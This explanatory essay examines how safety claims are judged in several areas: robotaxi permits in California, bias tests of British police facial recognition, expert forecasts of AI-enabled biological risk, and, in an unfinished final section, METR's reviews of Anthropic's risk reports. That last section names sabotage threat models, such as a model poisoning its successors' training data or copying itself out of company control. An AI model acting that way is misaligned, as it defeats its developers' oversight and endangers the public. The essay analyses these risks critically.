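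IIHS's researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, unlike in Cruise's comparison, but they still depended on crash reports filed by the companies and mileage volunteered by Waymo. They had no mileage for Cruise, so they could not calculate its crash rate. Even 50 million miles is too few to establish whether Waymo's cars kill people less often than human drivers, who would cause less than one death on average over that distance. The study also ends in 2024, before much of Waymo's growth.

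Waymo has also had failures. Federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025 into its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software that December. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars stuck at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. The city had warned in its 2023 rehearing application that driverless cars would need to cope with this situation.

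The commission approved Cruise and Waymo on the same day under the same rules, so its approval gave nobody a reason to trust one company more than the other. City agencies had treated them differently. In an early letter on Waymo's application, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and two other agencies did not oppose its commercial service and credited the company with seeking the city's advice. They formally protested Cruise's expansion. Two companies are too few to prove that the city judged them better than the commission did, and the city later challenged Waymo's permit as well.

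By August 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and permission to charge for driverless rides in 18 California counties, according to Electrek (2026). The commission's staff handled the latest expansion by letter, and the CPUC (2026) again described the request as seeking approval of an updated Passenger Safety Plan. IIHS president David Harkey has warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

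### Residents who had no vote

Votes from several people who judge independently can be better evidence than one person's opinion. If three commissioners each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. But the three commissioners who approved Cruise had the same staff analysis, relied on the same DMV permit, and were voting on whether Cruise had met the rules. Their agreement added very little to the evidence that its cars were safe.

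The vote did add legal authority, and the courts upheld it in Waymo's case, rejecting San Francisco's challenge to the company's permit in January 2025. The judges would have overturned the commission's findings only if "no reasonable person" could have reached them, according to *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. They accepted that the commission could concentrate on passengers because the DMV was responsible for safety on the road. They also found that the commission had enough evidence to conclude that Waymo's safety record was good.

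The decision therefore bound San Francisco's residents, although every member of the city's Board of Supervisors opposed it. It is harder to say whether the commission was morally entitled to impose the risk on them, because people who refuse to ride in a robotaxi can still meet one when they cross the street.

Unanimous consent would be an impossible standard. Human drivers also endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and a city that could veto any new risk could also deny people the benefits. Several organisations of blind people supported Cruise's application because driverless cars could help their members travel. California's elected governor appointed the commissioners, who heard six and a half hours of public comment before voting. If robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, keeping them off the road also puts pedestrians at risk.

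These are good reasons to let a state body decide over a city's objection, if it examines the risk to people outside the car. The commission acknowledged that public and passenger safety were inseparable, yet its staff assessed a plan written mainly for passengers and left the DMV to assess the driving. The DMV had the authority to consider pedestrians, but it did not hold the vote at which residents could object. Requiring the DMV to publish its safety assessment before the commission voted would have let residents challenge the judgement that mattered most to them.

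## Police facial recognition in Britain: a laboratory's accuracy test

British police forces rely on tests by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national institute for measurement, to defend their use of facial recognition. NPL has tested several of the algorithms they use or plan to use. In 2023 it reported mostly good results for live facial recognition cameras. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, said the study had given it the confidence to resume using them after a pause, according to Biometric Update. NPL found much worse results for a different algorithm, which forces across the country use to search custody photographs. Police chiefs learned of that problem in September 2024 and the public in December 2025.

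### Matches, thresholds and errors

Facial recognition software compares two images of faces and scores their similarity. In live facial recognition, cameras film people in a street and the software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. In retrospective facial recognition, an officer searches a large database for the faces most like that of an unknown suspect, whose image may come from CCTV.

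The police choose a threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. The false positive rate is the share of people not on the list whom the software matches to someone on it. The false negative rate is the share of people on the list whom the software fails to match. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

Each company's software scores matches on its own scale, so a threshold of 0.6 on one system cannot be compared with 0.6 on another. False positives also become more common as the watchlist grows, because each passer-by has more chances to resemble somebody on it.

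### The 2023 study

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC NeoFace software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, paid for the work through the Metropolitan Police. In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies, walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The National Physical Laboratory ran the recorded video against about 178,000 custody photographs. The photographs showed equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people.

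The police had never used a watchlist more than about a twentieth of that size. NPL chose such a long list because false matches are rare, and a list of realistic length would have produced too few to analyse. NPL also added the volunteers' photographs to the list, to measure how often the software recognised people who were on it.

| Threshold | People on the list recognised | Passes causing a false match | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
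|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 89% | 0.30% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The 0.60 row comes from a run with looser settings for detecting faces, which is why the software recognised more people there than at 0.58.)

Black volunteers triggered a disproportionate share of the false matches at thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58. At 0.60, the software's default, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference by ethnicity or sex. He recommended that the police use that threshold or a higher one where they could.

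He reached the same conclusion about missed matches at 0.60. The software recognised 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black volunteers, and 90% of men compared with 87% of women. It did worst with Black women, at 83%. A gap that large between Black women and everyone else would arise by chance 5.1% of the time, just above the conventional 5% limit for statistical significance.

### How "no significant difference" became "no bias"

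Readers drew opposite conclusions from the study. ID Tech Wire's *Does LFR Have a Racial Bias?* reported no statistically significant difference at the Metropolitan Police's settings, then restated this as "bias was eliminated from the system". Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, said the study confirmed significant race and sex biases that the police could reduce by changing the settings. The forces were more careful than either in their own summary of the live results, claiming only that there were settings with no statistically significant difference.

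According to PoliticsHome, Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, has argued that even the cautious version had a "weak statistical basis" because it depended on only seven false matches. Those were the seven people in the 0.60 row, who together caused twelve false alerts.

A significance test estimates how often a gap this large would appear by chance if the groups were really the same. When a gap isn't significant, there may be no real difference, or there may be too few cases to reveal one. Mansfield defined a system as "equitable" if the difference between groups was not statistically significant. This definition did not distinguish between the two possibilities, so a smaller study would have made a favourable verdict easier to get.

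If Black and Asian people were twice as likely as White people to trigger a false match, about two in every seven people falsely matched would be White, because White volunteers made 45% of the passes. With only seven cases, a simple test would show a significant difference only if none or all of them were White. The biased system would therefore pass this test about 91% of the time, and a fair system about 98% of the time. Since a fair system is less than 1.1 times as likely to pass as the biased one, a pass is almost worthless as evidence against a twofold difference. Even a system with a tenfold difference would pass about 42% of the time.

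None of the actual seven was White. If ethnicity made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1.5% (0.55⁷). All seven were also aged between 21 and 30, although that group made only about a quarter of the passes. These are rough checks on patterns picked out after seeing the results. Mansfield tested missed matches using each volunteer's rate, and the same approach to false alerts could still find nothing significant, because some of the seven caused several alerts. But the results lean towards a difference, so they are a poor basis for claiming there is none.

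The police's best defence is that errors are rare in real use. Mansfield estimated that, at a match threshold of 0.60, about one passer-by in 6,000 would cause a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000 photographs, and about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The police also say that officers check each alert before acting on it.

Those points limit the harm from errors, but they don't show that the errors fall equally. Using still photographs of the volunteers, Mansfield also estimated false match rates by race and sex for a typical Metropolitan Police watchlist at a match threshold of 0.60. About 1 in 4,300 Black men and 1 in 4,700 Black women would trigger a false match, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 White men or women. If 30,000 Black men walked past the camera, roughly a busy day's crowd in central London, about seven would trigger a false alert, compared with fewer than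 three out of 30,000 White men.

Some police claims of accuracy had even less support. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a police witness backed such a claim by saying the force had deployed its system 14 times in a year with no false positives. A system with a modest error rate could easily produce the same result in so few deployments.

Supporters of police use can fairly reply that these figures would not exist if the police had never used the cameras. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, argues that bans and moratoria prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to design good safeguards, and counts independent equitability audits among the benefits of continued use. NPL filmed its volunteers at real police deployments. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy also welcomed the study, in *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over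 police use* (2023), as an answer to calls for independent testing.

### The Police National Database algorithm

Forces also run an estimated 25,000 retrospective searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. They use software from a different company, Cognitec, to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office commissioned NPL to test the software, and NPL reused the images it had collected in 2022.

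The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that, when no threshold was set, the correct person came top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database. Accuracy was almost identical for every group. In 2023 Mansfield used the same measure to conclude that NEC's software was equitable for retrospective searches, and on that measure alone Cognitec's would have looked fair too. The serious differences appear when the police search for someone who isn't in the database, because any match is then an innocent person's photograph.

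| Threshold | People in the database found | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

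At a threshold of 0.80, searches with a Black woman's photograph returned a false match almost 100 times as often as searches with a White woman's. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so ethnicity alone doesn't explain the pattern. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was less than five times the rate for White women, but the gap between them was 57 percentage points, compared with about 10 at 0.80. A critic and a defender could each choose the threshold and comparison that suited their argument.

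At 0.85, NPL judged the differences too small to be statistically significant. Only about eight of the 3,914 searches for people outside the database returned a false match, and none involved a White volunteer. Under NPL's definition of equitability, the software could pass at that setting for the same reason that NEC's passed at 0.60. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed 13% of Black people in the database, compared with 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people. Those gaps were statistically significant.

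A false match can make a suspect of someone whose custody photograph is already in the database. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the image the police submitted. NPL therefore noted that the mix of people whose images the police submit can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does. Its test database was about a hundredth of the size of the real one, so false matches at any given threshold are probably more common in police work than in the test.

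### When police and officials knew

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied between racial groups. Their article is based partly on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). They also report that police chiefs learned in September 2024, after NPL reviewed the system for the Home Office, that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.

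The NPCC first responded by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In the documents, the NPCC acknowledged that the change reduced bias by race, age and sex but said it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

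A fall of that size is a reasonable concern, but it does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because the figure counts false matches as well as true ones. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct identifications by only 7 percentage points. But the police often search with poorer images than NPL's, and a blurred picture of the right person may score too low to pass a strict threshold. Forces could have investigated a sample of the discarded matches to find out how many were correct.

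The Home Office disclosed the bias in early December 2025, when it published NPL's report and launched a consultation on new legislation. It said the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". How limited those circumstances are depends on the threshold, and the Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which one the police were using. Outsiders therefore could not tell which of NPL's results applied to real searches.

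Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had also been unaware of the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She called this "disappointing".

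The Home Office had already responded to the bad result by buying a replacement algorithm, and it argued that trained officers reviewed every match before taking further action. But the police publicly cited the favourable study to justify resuming live recognition, while the unfavourable one stayed out of public view for more than a year and the software stayed in use. The NPCC decided, on the public's behalf, that more leads were worth more bias, and people whose photographs were in the database had no chance to object. Fussey told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

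Essex Police responded differently to an unfavourable finding. PoliticsHome reported that the force used another live facial recognition algorithm at a threshold of 0.55, which the force said followed testing by the University of Cambridge. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that it suspended its cameras in March 2026 after academics found that they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups. The force later revised its procedures and said it was confident that it could resume using the cameras.

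### Courts, regulators and a new law in 2026

Officers' checks do not always catch a false match. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a retrospective search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. They handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made a visual assessment before the arrest, but acknowledged to Choudhury in writing that bias in the technology might have contributed. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of false matches.

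In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner, after the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition software matched him to a photograph of his brother. He and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy, partly on grounds of discrimination. The High Court dismissed the case in April 2026, finding that the revised policy placed sufficient legal constraints on how officers used the cameras. The ruling supports the force's claim that it is allowed to use the system, but the court was judging the policy, and its decision does not change the error rates that NPL measured.

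In August the ICO published audits of five forces. It found that they complied better with data protection law in live recognition than in retrospective searches. It made 107 recommendations and raised concerns about the national database's algorithm. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also questioned ministers about NPL's results. In a letter to the Home Secretary, the committee noted that the policing minister had acknowledged the concern about bias but had emphasised that algorithms do not make the decisions.

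The replacement for Cognitec's algorithm comes from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it with the same images, from about 400 volunteers. In December 2025 a Home Office spokesperson said it had "no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November 2026, went further and described it as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The department had expected the algorithm to enter service in 2026, but now says forces can start adopting it in 2027.

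In the same announcement, ministers promised a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. They also plan a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's response to its consultation, says the new body will take over and expand the work of existing overseers. In *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition*, Big Brother Watch complains that ministers sat on the public's responses for more than six months while the cameras spread.

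The testing requirement's effect will depend on what counts as a pass. If a test only has to show no statistically significant difference, a force could satisfy the law with a test too small to detect a difference. Parliament could prevent this by setting the largest difference in error rates it will accept and requiring tests big enough to detect it. It could also make forces publish the threshold they actually use.

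## Expert forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Nobody can safely test whether an AI model would help someone start an epidemic, so developers and governments rely partly on expert estimates. OpenAI never published the numbers from the forecasters it recruited before launching GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, published estimates of biological risk in its 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Later results showed that experts had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. They had also expected it to help beginners in a laboratory much more than it did.

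### The 2025 survey

The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done well in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and the median expert put it at 0.3%.

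Respondents then gave new estimates for thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failing experiments. In another, AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

| What the experts assumed | Median chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
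| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The last row includes two kinds of safeguards. AI companies would keep the weights of their most capable models (the files needed to run them) private and guard against jailbreaks. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. The institute's summary gives no equivalent figure for the virology test, so it does not support quoting the 0.4% as a reduction from 1.5%.

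In the middle rows, the median forecast is lower for a world in which half of non-experts can make influenza than for one in which a model does well on a written test, even though the first sounds much more dangerous. Rough estimates from a few dozen people can easily produce a result like that, which is a good reason not to treat a difference of a quarter of a percentage point as meaningful.

Respondents estimated that a model matching the virologists would multiply the risk by five, and most did not expect this until after 2030. The institute then tested OpenAI's o3 model with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that it had already matched them by April 2025.

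### Which arguments the survey supports

A developer whose model matched the virologists could cite the survey as a reason to strengthen its safeguards and keep the weights private. A government could cite it to support compulsory DNA screening. The stakes are large enough to justify some expense. The epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so if its annual chance rises by 1.2 percentage points, that adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

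The survey gives much weaker support to a developer who cites its 0.3% risk estimate to justify releasing such a model. Respondents gave that estimate when they thought the capability was years away. Once o3 had matched the virologists, their 1.5% estimate was the relevant one.

A developer also could not attribute the 0.4% figure to its own safeguards. That estimate assumes protections at other companies as well as its own, and a law that a company has no power to enact.

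Critics of AI companies can also misuse the numbers. The experts were imagining a world in which some model had the ability, so the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% doesn't measure the effect of releasing one model. If several models already have the ability, releasing another may add little risk. A forecaster who learns that AI has matched virologists by early 2026 may also conclude that AI is advancing faster in general, and raise the estimate partly for that reason. The forecasts don't isolate the effect of the test-passing ability itself.

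Nobody can treat the forecasts as permission either, because the institute asked how likely an epidemic was, not whether the risk was acceptable.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to show explicitly how capability translates into risk. He multiplied estimates of how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would grow into an epidemic. He considered only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five, and counted any outbreak with more than 10,000 deaths as an epidemic. He estimated that if AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

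Righetti's central estimates are close to the survey's, but he was very unsure of them. His 90% range was 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI assistance and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. His method lets a critic see which input to dispute, such as the share of capable people who would ever attempt an attack.

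### What happened when beginners tried

METR (2026) notes that o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet only. Both groups received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to ask for.

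The tasks used a harmless virus to model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

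So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence on its own. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There was therefore about a 64% chance of finding no significant difference if AI had doubled the odds, and at least a 95% chance if AI had made no difference. That gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.5 in favour of no effect over a doubling. The combined estimate is more informative because it makes very large benefits unlikely for those models and users.

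A developer could fairly cite the trial by Hong and colleagues against a claim that mid-2025 chatbots gave beginners the skills of a virologist. The developer could not use it to show that a newer model is safe, or to reassure people about trained biologists, whom the trial did not study. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Participants also received only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

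The trial had one possible conflict of interest. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their main measure in advance and blinded the assessors to which group had produced each sample, which would have made it hard for a funder to bias the result.

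### Errors in both directions

While the trial was under way, the institute asked 77 people to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their median forecasts with the results:

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
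| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for the AI group was much too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The virologists overestimated beginners the most, perhaps because the work had become routine to them. But they also expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, and may have been the most accurate on that point. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

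On written and coding tests, by contrast, forecasters tended to underestimate AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel what share of a set of hard programming problems the best model would solve. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so the five that GPT-5.2 solved were a smaller advance than the percentages suggest. However, the institute had also found that forecasters underestimated AI on three other benchmarks.

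These errors don't cancel out. People can cite the benchmarks to argue that the experts' estimate of epidemic risk is too low, or the trial to argue that it is too high. To correct the estimate, a forecaster would need to know how much each kind of progress affects the number of people who could and would make a dangerous virus.

Newer evidence suggests that the gap between models' test results and their practical usefulness may narrow. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the trial participants' conversations with the models. It found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the beginners back. It also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that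 people with limited training could use AI to perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done at a computer. Neither study measured what a beginner with a 2026 model can do at the bench.

### Why rare events make calibration hard to check

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they rate at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Daily rain forecasts soon provide enough cases to check a forecaster's calibration, but forecasts of epidemics that kill 100,000 people do not, because such epidemics are rare.

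If one expert puts the annual chance of an AI-enabled epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the probability of a decade without one is 97% under the lower estimate and 86% under the higher. Ten years without an epidemic therefore favour the lower estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 250 such years, and AI would hardly stay the same for that long. An epidemic would favour the higher estimate by a ratio of only 5.

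The usual ways of scoring forecasts have the same problem. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), and lower scores are better. If no epidemic occurs, the two experts' forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% score 0.000009 and 0.000225, which both look excellent. On a question that resolves "yes", forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.25 and 0.16, a difference more than 400 times as large. A forecaster's record therefore depends almost entirely on questions with less extreme odds. Righetti cites a related warning that checking predictions of rare events against the past provides little information.

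Even a good forecasting record on ordinary questions may not settle a disagreement about catastrophes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks with 169 people. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. But they disagreed about the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the end of 2030. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.25% and the experts' was 1.22%, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports. The estimates differed almost fivefold even after the groups had months to discuss their reasoning, and the groups' similar records give an outsider no basis for choosing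 between them.

### What a median hides

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 respondents how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. The median alone doesn't show this 200-fold difference.

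The average of a set of forecasts can matter more for a decision than the median. For example, five hypothetical forecasts of 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5% have a median of 0.3% but an average of about 1.3%. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the average is the probability to use when calculating expected losses. A decision-maker who would wait at any risk above 0.5% should then wait, even though the median is below that threshold.

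The median has the advantage that one careless answer barely moves it, whereas removing the 5% forecast lowers the average to 0.35%. Which to use depends on whether the highest forecaster knows something the others don't or guessed badly, which neither number shows. Readers therefore need the spread of forecasts and the reasons behind the extreme ones.

Comparing medians can also mislead. The median estimate in the 2025 survey rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the two figures may come from different experts. Some experts may have raised their estimates twentyfold and others not at all.

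Sixty-five of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, partly because respondents had all seen the trial's results, which is a good reason to agree. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, and people who move towards the group's answer make it look more certain without adding information.

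### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some favourable verdicts claim far lower risks than these, such as one in a million. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why readers should rarely accept such a number as it stands. A calculated risk is the probability of harm if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The argument may be flawed, in which case harm may be much more likely.

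Either the argument is sound or it is flawed, so the total probability of harm is the sum of the two cases, each weighted by how likely it is:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

(The vertical bar means "if".) Suppose an assessor puts the risk at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that harm would have a 1% probability if it did. Then:

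P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possible flaw. If the assessor refined the calculation and lowered the estimate to one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning must be vastly greater than that.

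Doubt about the argument raises the estimated risk here because the claimed probability of disaster is so low that almost any alternative is higher. If the claimed probability were 99.99%, doubt would lower the estimate.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into a wrong background theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. To estimate how often serious errors occur in general, Ord and colleagues look at retractions of scientific papers. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

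A flawed safety argument can still reach the right conclusion. An American particle collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in an argument for its safety. When they repaired the argument, the estimated risk was still below one in a trillion a year. The probability of harm if the argument is flawed therefore matters as much as the probability of a flaw, and is usually harder to estimate.

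The obvious objection is that anyone can use the formula to make any activity look dangerous. With the claimed risk fixed at one in a million, the answer depends almost entirely on the two numbers that the critic supplies:

| Chance of a flaw | If harm then has a 0.01% probability | If harm then has a 1% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 10% | 11 in a million | about 1,000 in a million |

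Ord and colleagues consider the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They reply that with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. A decision-maker should therefore compare the risk of proceeding with the risk of waiting, applying the same doubts to both. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that a sufficiently terrible outcome could justify prohibiting almost anything, however tiny its probability. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That answer works for forecasts like 0.3% and 1.5%, but not for a risk that looks large only because a critic chose inputs that favour a high estimate.

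An assessor should estimate the chance that an argument is flawed from how often similar arguments have failed, and the chance of harm if it is flawed from what a reasonable person would believe without the argument. Adding a second independent argument can reduce the correction for possible flaws. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two laboratory tests that share a mistaken assumption about how people use AI are not independent, because they would fail together.

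The correction barely changes a forecast of 0.3%. On the same assumptions, a 0.1% chance of a flaw would raise it to only about 0.301%. A careful forecaster has also already allowed for being wrong, so applying the correction would count the same doubt twice. The correction matters more when a developer cites a reassuring result to claim there is no added risk.

For example, a developer might argue that because beginners gained nothing in the novice trial, releasing its new model would not add to the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this argument is wrong, because the model is better than those in the trial or people have learned to use AI more effectively. The 2025 survey suggests that AI that helped many non-experts make influenza would add about one percentage point to the annual risk of an epidemic. If the risk would rise by that much when the argument is wrong, the expected increase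 is 0.2 percentage points, two-thirds of the experts' original estimate of the entire risk.

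## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A safety argument deserves more trust if a competent outsider has looked for flaws in it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let METR do this three times. Each time, METR examined all or part of a risk report, a document in which a developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level, and agreed with the conclusion. But in its May 2026 review, METR also found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

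### The claims under review

Two of the reports concern sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successors' training data or copy itself out of the company's control. METR assessed these reports in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

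METR's May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers one section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). That section is about the danger that a model able to do researchers' work could advance AI development, or a field such as weapons research, faster than anyone could prepare for the results.

| | Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Automated research, May 2026 |
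|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models |
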